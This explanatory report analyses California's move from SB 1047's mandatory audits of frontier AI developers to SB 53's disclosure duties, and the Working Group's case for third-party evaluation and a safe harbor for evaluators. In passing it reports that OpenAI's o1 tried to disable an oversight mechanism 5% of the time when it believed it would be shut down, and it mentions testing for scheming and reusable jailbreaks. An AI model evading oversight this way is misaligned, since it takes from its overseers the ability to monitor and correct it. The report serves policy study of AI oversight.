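# California's shift from mandatory audits of frontier AI developers to disclosure of third-party assessment

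## Audits, evaluations and disclosure: the background

In the United States, the rules for companies that build the most capable AI models come mostly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it. It does not require developers to let outsiders assess their models. The previous year's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked three experts to lead a study of what California should do instead. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models produced that study, and SB 53 followed. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection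 called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor's.

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California then passed two laws that regulate who may conduct AI audits but don't require developers to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that by November 2026 Newsom was recommending mandatory independent testing. California is therefore again considering something close to the audit requirement it rejected, which makes how much disclosure achieves on its own a practical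 question there.

### The terms of SB 53

The act defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Only a handful of models had crossed the threshold when Illinois also adopted it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expected about 30 to have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

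A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the act's duties fall on these companies. Smaller firms with equally capable models have lighter duties.

The act defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm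 that accumulates one person at a time therefore falls outside the definition, however large the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, gives the same reading of the act, placing emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm in a class of risk that it marks as missing from both the California and the New York law.

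Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer largely chooses the contents, including its own danger thresholds, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what the company discloses. The developer must also publish a *transparency report* for each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases. Many developers already issue system cards, which are their own accounts of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and a system card that contains the required information can serve as the report.

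### Three duties a law can impose

A legislature that wants outsiders involved in AI safety can choose among three requirements for developers. It can require an *audit*, in which an outsider checks whether the developer followed a rule or its own safety plan. It can require an *evaluation*, in which an outsider tests the model itself, for example to find out whether it helps with a cyberattack. Or it can require only *disclosure*, in which the developer states publicly whether anyone audited it or evaluated its model.

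Northfield, a hypothetical developer, has $800 million in revenue and a new model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In its published framework, Northfield promises to spend at least 14 days before any release testing the model on 40 cyberattack exercises, to hold the model back if it completes 20 or more, and to let its safety committee vote only after seeing the results. Northfield's own staff run the test and count 17 completed exercises. The committee approves the release, and the model goes on sale.

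Under an audit duty, an outside auditor asks for the test logs and the committee's minutes. The auditor finds that the testing lasted nine days and that the committee voted before the last results were in, and reports both as departures from the framework. The auditor can do this without ever using the model, and the audit report may contain nothing about how dangerous the model is. If Northfield had promised two days of testing and carried out two days, the same auditor would have found that the testing complied with the framework.

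Under an evaluation duty, outside testers receive the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, and spend three weeks on the same 40 exercises. They have more practice than Northfield's staff at drawing out what a model can do, and they get it to complete 23. By Northfield's own rule, the company should have held the model back, though the testers do not know when the committee voted.

A minimal disclosure duty requires only a sentence in the transparency report. Northfield might write that an outside firm tested the model for cyber risk before release, or that no outside evaluator took part. Either sentence, if true, would satisfy the duty without telling readers about the nine days or the 23 exercises. SB 53 requires somewhat more, including a summary of the developer's own risk assessments. But even the single sentence has some use, because a customer, journalist or legislator who reads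 that nobody outside the company evaluated the model can ask why, and a company that lied about it would risk a civil penalty.

Practitioners do not separate "audit" and "evaluation" this sharply. Brundage and colleagues write that an evaluation can examine a company as well as a model, and that a proper audit of a frontier developer includes both checking its claims and assessing its systems, with access to non-public information. They sort such audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks, take the company's statements largely at face value, and might conclude that they found no evidence that its systems reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, they work for months, reproduce the company's tests and confirm that it followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to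 $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. The third level looks very difficult to them at present, and the fourth, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, looks infeasible. A statute that requires only an "audit" does not specify which level of assurance it requires.

### Who counts as an outsider

The usual way to classify assessors is by their relationship to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the Working Group's final report, distinguishes first-party assessment by the developer's own staff, second-party assessment by contractors, and third-party assessment by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, makes the same division and counts the big consulting firms that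 sell audits as second parties.

Other writers use the same terms differently enough to mislead readers. Suppose Northfield hires a firm to audit it. Bommasani and colleagues would call that firm a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) could class it as a third party, because there a second party is someone on the other side of a contract, such as a government agency checking a product it is buying. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) would call it an "internal" auditor, as it does any auditor that has a contract with the audited company.

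SB 53 mentions third parties and third-party evaluators but defines neither term. For comparing state laws, the broad sense of third-party assessment is the workable one. It covers any examination of a model, or of a developer's safety practice, by someone outside the developer, whether or not the developer pays. To judge how independent the assessor was, readers also need to know who paid, what the assessor could see, and who decided what to publish.

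The most familiar of these concerns is that auditors paid by the companies they examine have a reason not to displease them. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators of AI models also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so the pressure would remain even without fees. Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported the following month. Saurous was worried that a company might not want to work with the same auditor again.

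Most evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has. This lets them find some faults, but judging the worst a model could do requires a version without safeguards, and judging whether the company kept to its procedures requires internal records. Assessors without a contract struggle to get either, according to *AI auditing*, and can face retaliation from the company after they publish. This has led to proposals for a *safe harbor*, a legal or contractual promise that developers will not sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Developers that do share non-public information with outsiders typically negotiate the terms case by case, in contracts the public rarely sees. Many of the people who test a model before its release are therefore probably not third parties under the strict definition.

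The same contracts can also govern publication. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing and scope and whether its results are published. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and many don't explain how the evaluators did the testing. If Northfield had the right to withhold its testers' finding of 23 exercises, the public would have only the company's figure of 17. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want disclosure, for every outside evaluation, of how much time and access the evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and what the evaluator was free to reveal.

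These two accounts warrant some caution. The 48 names on *Frontier AI Auditing* include employees of METR and of Apollo Research, another testing organization, who could get more work from an audit requirement. Rishi Bommasani worked on both documents, so they are not independent. The assessors' admissions that they depend on developers deserve more weight, because they go against the assessors' own interest.

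### The main assessors

Two private organizations and two government bodies come up most often. METR, a nonprofit, tests how much AI systems can do without human help. It also reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level of assurance they define. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them. Bommasani and colleagues cite one result from this line of work, which OpenAI published in the system card for its o1 model. When o1 was led to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time.

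The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar testing for the federal government and also works on measurement and standards. Both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also note that a few collaborations with government institutes have involved deeper access than most evaluators get, including access to internal documents and a model's written-out reasoning.

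### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047. |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| June 17, 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report. |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| March 2026 | New York enacts a chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, a later bill with the changes the governor demanded in return for signing. |
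| July 6, 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, with yearly independent audits from January 1, 2028. |
| September 9, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, California's laws on AI auditors. |
| September 18, 2026 | Newsom issues an executive order that brings forward some of the deadlines in those two laws. |
| November 18, 2026 | Newsom releases recommendations for mandatory independent testing, which would need legislation. |

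## The audit SB 1047 would have required, and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to anyone who trained a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power.

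Unlike SB 53, the bill had no revenue test. It would have applied to Northfield, the hypothetical developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, if the model's computing power had cost $150 million but not if it had cost $90 million, whatever Northfield's revenue. No model on the market was large enough for the bill to cover when legislators took up the audit question. The most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

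### What the auditor would have checked

The audit would have covered safety duties that began before training. The bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, and to be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of SB 53's frontier AI framework. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to carry out the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

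Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity.

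Under these duties, an auditor would have had to check more than whether the company kept its own promises. If Northfield had promised only two days of cyberattack testing and completed them, the auditor would still have had to ask whether two days amounted to reasonable care.

The bill gave only loose guidance on that question. It listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but set no minimum amount of testing. Two competent auditors could have reached different conclusions about the same two days of testing. The bill also guaranteed auditors access to unredacted materials but did not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could therefore have reviewed all of Northfield's records without learning what more experienced testers could get the model to do.

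The commentator thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This fairly describes the protocol, but the bill's duty of reasonable care and ban on risky releases went further.

### The yearly audit, step by step

From January 1, 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to retain a third-party auditor each year. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the duties above and with a further duty to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

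SB 1047 would have required the auditor's report to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, and to list any violations and any recommendations for improvement. The report would also have had to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign it.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to publish the audit report and send the published version to the Attorney General. The developer could have redacted passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential by law. It would have had to keep the full version for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could have demanded the full version, but members of the public could not have obtained it through a records request. The chief technology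 officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

The bill would have required auditors to follow best practices, but not to hold a licence or accreditation. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have written binding rules on auditors' independence and integrity, and the new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve those rules before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five of the Board's nine members. The Board was to include experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, as well as members from the AI industry and the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

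The agency's first rules were due by January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, and the field had few. The text also contained wrong cross-references. The audit clause pointed auditors to the subsection on computing thresholds instead of the one on audit rules, and the penalty for auditors' misrepresentations cited the developer's duty to publish. Courts could probably have interpreted the text as intended despite both errors.

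### Penalties

The Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. Northfield, which used $150 million of computing power, would have faced at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

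Wiener added that condition in August to address concerns about premature enforcement, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The change made the audit duty hard to enforce directly. If Northfield had not hired an auditor, nobody would have been hurt, and the Attorney General would have struggled to show an imminent threat. The state could still have asked a court to order an audit, but Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. Pressure on Northfield would more likely have come from the public, who could see that it had published no audit report.

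Auditors were more exposed to fines because the state could fine them without proving harm. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations if an auditor intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules.

### The dispute over audits in 2024

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit requirement months after Wiener introduced the bill. Under the early June 2024 draft, developers were to use third-party auditors "as appropriate," and auditors could seek accreditation. The committee then made audits mandatory from 2028. Under its version, a developer could not use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. The committee approved the amended bill 8–0 on June 18, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

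The final bill set a start date two years earlier than the June version had and dropped the certificate. Its consequences were considerably weaker, because an auditor's finding of violations would no longer have blocked a release by itself. The developer would still have been subject to the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Supporters said little about why audits in particular were needed. The committee defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The August amendments let companies redact parts of the protocols they published, and Calvin argued that audits would help ensure they did so appropriately. An auditor who had seen the original could tell whether a company had redacted trade secrets or material that was merely embarrassing.

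Opponents concentrated on other parts of the bill. In April, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called the requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In a later letter, which the committee quoted in June, CalChamber and allied trade associations objected to vague duties, harsh penalties and liability for what other people did with a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. None of the passages the committee quoted, from either side, mentions audits. But both sides were responding to drafts in which third-party audits were still optional, and companies had another two months to object to a mandatory audit, so the omission is only weak evidence that the industry accepted one.

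One objection did bear on whether audits were workable. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Sherman was criticizing the whole bill, but the complaint applies especially to audits, because auditors need a standard to audit against. The legislature's solution was to have the Government Operations Agency write rules, but these were not due until after the first audits.

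There would probably also have been too few competent auditors by January 2026. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called AI auditing a "nascent industry", and when it proposed adding an audit to that bill, it gave the industry until 2030 to grow. Even the least demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe were still new in 2026. An ordinary compliance auditor could have done some of the work, such as comparing Northfield's test logs with its protocol. Far fewer people could have judged whether the tests were good enough, which the reasonable-care standard also required.

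The votes are weak evidence of legislators' views on audits. According to LegiPlex, the Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May, before audits were mandatory, and in August the Assembly passed the final version 48–16 and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day. The additional no votes in the Senate came after many other amendments and a summer of lobbying.

### The veto message

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most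 basic functions" of large systems. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology. He also worried about curtailing innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's veto message does not contain the words "audit" or "auditor." He mentioned the Board once, when describing the bill, without criticizing the Board. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable.

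Newsom's objection to regulating models by size concerned which models the bill covered, so removing the audit would not have answered it. The objection had some merit. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold each year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in June. A dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and places most of its duties on large companies. Either he had changed his mind about using size, or he objected to it less in a law with lighter duties.

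Newsom's complaint about stringent standards comes closest to an objection to the audit. The bill would have required a yearly audit even for a model that only drafted marketing emails. But it would also have required the protocol and the shutdown capability for that model, and Newsom did not single out any of these requirements. He called for empirical analysis of AI systems and capabilities, and did not ask whether audits work. That call could in principle extend to audits, since in 2024 there was hardly any record of frontier AI audits to show whether they reduced risk. He used "false sense of security" only about the bill's focus on large models, although a critic could argue that a shallow audit also gives false reassurance.

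Other accounts of the veto mention no objection to audits. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that Newsom's office said the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution". Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Working Group grew out of that announcement. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" to the bill from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

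That resistance may have influenced Newsom, but its timing does not prove that it did. His veto message gives only the reasons he was willing to state publicly, and because he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole, he did not need to comment on every clause. He may have had no objection to audits, counted them among the stringent standards, or disliked them for reasons he kept private. The message therefore does not show that he vetoed SB 1047 because of its audits, or that he would have signed a bill that kept them and dropped the size threshold. The bill's successive drafts can show when the audit requirement appeared and how it changed, but not why individual legislators supported it. Finding out whether the audits contributed to the veto would require staff memos, records of meetings with the companies, or the recollections of Newsom's advisers.

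## The Working Group's case for third-party assessment and protection of evaluators

Newsom asked three people to lead the study he announced with the veto: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and 18 others advised them or helped with the writing. Bommasani and colleagues wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions. They offered principles that state officials "could consider" and took no position on any bill.

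MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a policy newsletter article on the group's first draft, reports that Li had lobbied against SB 1047. MultiState was therefore surprised at how closely the draft's principles resembled that bill, which Newsom had vetoed.

In a December 2024 update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a round of public comment and a final report by summer 2025. It published the draft on March 18, 2025, and the final text on June 17. More than 60 people and organizations commented in between, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. Outside experts also reviewed the draft. One of them, Miles Brundage, later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he links the two documents, as Bommasani does.

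### Why disclosure would not be enough

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that the state should draw on developers' knowledge, since developers know their technology best, but that others should be able to check it. In 2024 developers published little that others could check. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they make public, gave them an average of 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for information about the effects of their models once in use. The scores are based on reports that the developers submitted, and Bommasani, the group's lead writer, is also the index's first author.

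The group wanted more disclosure but argued that developers can publish only what they know, and that they do not fully understand their models' risks on their own. Even if Northfield published everything it knew, readers would see its staff's count of 17 cyberattack exercises, not the 23 that more practiced outsiders could reach. A penalty for false statements would not solve this problem, because it can arise even when developers are honest.

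In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, noted that the research organization Epoch AI got substantially different results from OpenAI when it tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Differences in how the two organizations ran the test could explain the gap, so OpenAI did not necessarily make a mistake. Even so, the case shows that readers can learn something from a second measurement when the first is already public.

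Bommasani and colleagues then give three advantages of third-party assessment. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than developers employ or hire. Their backgrounds and expertise are more varied than those of a developer's staff, so they may notice harms the staff would overlook. They also have less reason to soften their findings, because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

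A hired auditor has few of these advantages. The auditor in SB 1047 would have been a second party under the group's definitions, and one firm cannot match the numbers or variety of thousands of independent testers. But an auditor could read internal records and discover that Northfield's testing lasted nine days instead of the promised 14, which outside testers could not. The three advantages the group lists are therefore good reasons to let many people test models, but they only partly support a yearly audit.

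Finally, Bommasani and colleagues argued that if developers had to publish their safety measures and outsiders verified them, a company that cut corners would stand out and attract scrutiny. They expected this to make companies compete on safety in a "race to the top". They also expected companies to benefit, because a developer that could prove it followed best practice might face less risk from lawsuits.

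They cite no study showing that AI developers respond this way. For developers to do so, customers would have to care enough about safety to change suppliers, and the published results would have to be comparable. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that companies use different technical methods to assess the same risk, which makes direct comparison difficult, and that some had recently become less transparent under competitive pressure. It also cited more encouraging earlier results from the transparency index, in which developers met an average of 37 of 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Public comparison may have pushed companies to publish more, although that doesn't mean their models became safer.

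### What the tobacco and energy cases support

The Working Group turned to history because direct evidence about the most serious risks of AI is still limited. Bommasani and colleagues studied the early internet, the tobacco industry and the energy industry, focusing on moments when regulation might have changed the outcome. They used the internet mainly to argue for building in safety early, and based their historical case for outside checks on tobacco and energy.

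By the 1950s, researchers outside the tobacco industry had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasized uncertainty and supported research organizations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive said. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first regulation, two years later, required only one line on cigarette packs, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew. In a 1998 settlement, the four largest companies agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over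 the first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary. But independent research on smoking was already public, and the industry still delayed regulation. The public lacked the companies' own findings, and a duty to publish them would have made the campaign of doubt much harder to run. A company willing to deceive the public might still have published a misleading selection, which only someone with access to its files could have caught. The case therefore supports requiring companies to disclose their internal research and auditing whether the disclosure is complete. It gives less support to more outside testing of the product, because outsiders had already found the main danger.

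The warning on cigarette packs also shows that a required disclosure can achieve little. It was true, but it gave smokers far less information than the companies had. Northfield's single sentence about its outside testers would have the same weakness.

The energy case is similar. In 1968, a Stanford Research Institute report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. It described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide concentrations by 2000 as realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The Stanford engineer John Laurmann told the trade association's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980,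 the association published a booklet that played down climate risks.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that third-party risk assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed. But the trade association already had advice from outsiders. The Stanford Research Institute had written the 1968 report, and Laurmann worked at a university. Independent academic projections also agreed with the companies' internal ones. Another private expert study for the association would probably have changed little. A duty to publish the internal findings, or an assessor free to speak publicly, might have helped more. The energy case therefore supports disclosure and assessors who control their own findings, but it offers little support for outside assessments that the company can keep private.

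The group's first argument is that disclosure is limited because AI developers do not understand their models well enough. The tobacco and oil histories do not fit this argument well, because those companies understood the danger and concealed it. The case for protecting evaluators is stronger for AI than for either industry. Researchers could study smokers or the atmosphere without a company's permission, but they usually have to use an AI model to find out what it can do, and the developer sets the terms of use.

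Comparisons like these can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened, but not how likely AI developers are to repeat it. They also cannot show how much an audit would have helped, because the group does not compare the tobacco and oil companies with similar companies that were audited. Some commenters objected to the choice of cases, saying that AI companies already publish safety reports and system cards and are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

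The group also briefly cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of successful regulation. In each case, the government set binding requirements for the product itself. New cars in the United States, for instance, have had to come with seat belts since 1968. These examples support the group's point that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they provide little evidence of what disclosure or audits achieve without such requirements.

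### The safe harbor for evaluators

Most major models are available to the public through an online service or as downloadable files, so Bommasani and colleagues saw permission as the main obstacle for people who want to test released models. Developers' terms of service often prohibit research on safety and trustworthiness. To find out whether Northfield's model helps with cyberattacks, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may look exactly like the misuse the terms prohibit. Northfield could close the researcher's account or sue. Even if it never did either, a researcher who depends on the account for other work might decide not to run the test.

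*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had described this problem a year earlier. It reported that many researchers were hesitant to red team OpenAI's models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their faults. Developers often claimed to support independent research but did not clearly state when testing would break their rules. Enforcement was often lax, but researchers still could not tell in advance whether a particular test would be tolerated. The image-generation company Midjourney had added penalties to its terms, including account suspension and legal action, that could deter research into whether its system infringed copyright.

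This evidence came partly from the authors' discussions with colleagues. It is good evidence that researchers felt uncertain, but not of how many tests never happened as a result. In March 2024, the month the paper appeared, an open letter asking for a safe harbor for outside evaluators drew more than 350 signatures. Bommasani and colleagues cite the letter and adopt its proposal.

The Working Group compares the safe harbor to the protection that independent cybersecurity testers receive. Software companies commonly promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, follow stated rules and report what they find. This gives testers some legal certainty and companies a chance to fix flaws before criminals learn of them. AI evaluators would receive similar protection for safety research in the public interest.

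The Working Group did not specify who would qualify as an evaluator, who would judge good faith, or whether the protection should come from a statute or from developers' own terms. It named both account bans and legal action as deterrents, but a safe harbor could cover only one of them. If a law only barred lawsuits, Northfield could still end the research by closing the researcher's account.

Bommasani and colleagues spend longer on what evaluators should do with their findings. They want rules on which systems to test and how much notice to give a developer before publishing. They also want a way to share findings with everyone affected, because different developers' models can have the same flaw. Prior work has shown that a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can often be reused on other companies' models. A researcher who found one in Northfield's model might therefore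 also need to warn several of its competitors.

A safe harbor of this kind would protect people who test a model they can already use. It would not give them the model before release, a version without safeguards, or the company's internal records. A protected researcher could run the 40 cyberattack exercises on the model Northfield sells, but could not learn that the safety committee voted before the last results arrived. The tobacco and energy cases both depended on this kind of internal information.

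Bommasani and colleagues do not name any developer that already offered this protection in June 2025, or any statute that granted it. SB 53 did not grant it. In its response to the March draft, Anthropic said that it supplemented its own testing with third-party testing, but it did not mention a safe harbor. A company can arrange outside testing without giving everyone else permission to test. Where no law protects evaluators, their protection depends on terms that the developer writes and can change.

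### What changed after the March draft

The March draft already supported outside assessment. CalMatters (2025) listed independent outside evaluation of advanced models among the group's suggestions. The draft also contained the safe harbor, which the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed.

Some readers could have thought the safe harbor was meant to protect AI developers, because in AI policy the term can also mean a limit on a developer's own liability, for example if it meets certain safety standards. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, called safe harbors that limit ordinary liability for harm "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards. The final text added that the group's proposal would protect third-party researchers, not AI companies.

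Bommasani and colleagues also added that states could use the expertise and technical infrastructure of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations. This was a step toward government testing, though they did not say developers would have to take part. They put more emphasis on the incentives of everyone involved in assessment, including auditors and regulators. They also strengthened the lesson they drew from tobacco. In the draft, according to MultiState, they had blamed the suppression of independent research for limited consumer choice and "suboptimal social outcomes". In the final version, they added that this suppression undermined states' efforts to protect consumers and led to expensive litigation.

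The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the draft left out third-party assessments before a model's release, and asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how much time and access any outside evaluators had before release, but they don't propose a way to get evaluators that access. Northfield could meet this recommendation by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Other commenters warned that the field was immature and lacked evaluation standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The group recorded these criticisms but didn't propose how to train or accredit evaluators.

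### Whether the group called for a mandatory audit

In the Working Group's report, Bommasani and colleagues call third-party assessment "essential" and independent verification "necessary", but they never say that a developer must hire an auditor. Nor do they say how often audits should take place, what an auditor should check or what should happen to a company that refuses an audit. They do favor a legal duty to publish, writing that transparency "begins with requirements on industry to publish information about their systems".

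In a few passages, Bommasani and colleagues come close to endorsing mandatory audits. They write that their historical cases show the importance of third-party auditing, and suggest that auditing could help put developers on an equal footing once there is agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them. They also consider it appropriate in some cases for developers to disclose information only to a government agency or a certified auditor. They list third-party assessment among the policies for which legislators might set a threshold, so they evidently regarded a requirement as a possibility. They mention bills in New York and Illinois that would require annual third-party audits, but neither endorse nor criticize the requirement.

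The Working Group's recommendations are narrower than its arguments. In the introduction, the group recommends policies that generate evidence, including access for third-party researchers, public disclosure, and the reporting of harmful incidents. Under one of its eight key principles, it says the safe harbor "can enable" greater transparency. Law firms disagree about whether this is a recommendation. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) treats it as one, while National Law Review describes the group as only "implicitly" calling for the safe harbor. The first reading seems fairer, since the group presents the principles as its advice to policymakers. The group also argues at length for independent verification of developers' claims, but does not recommend a particular legal duty.

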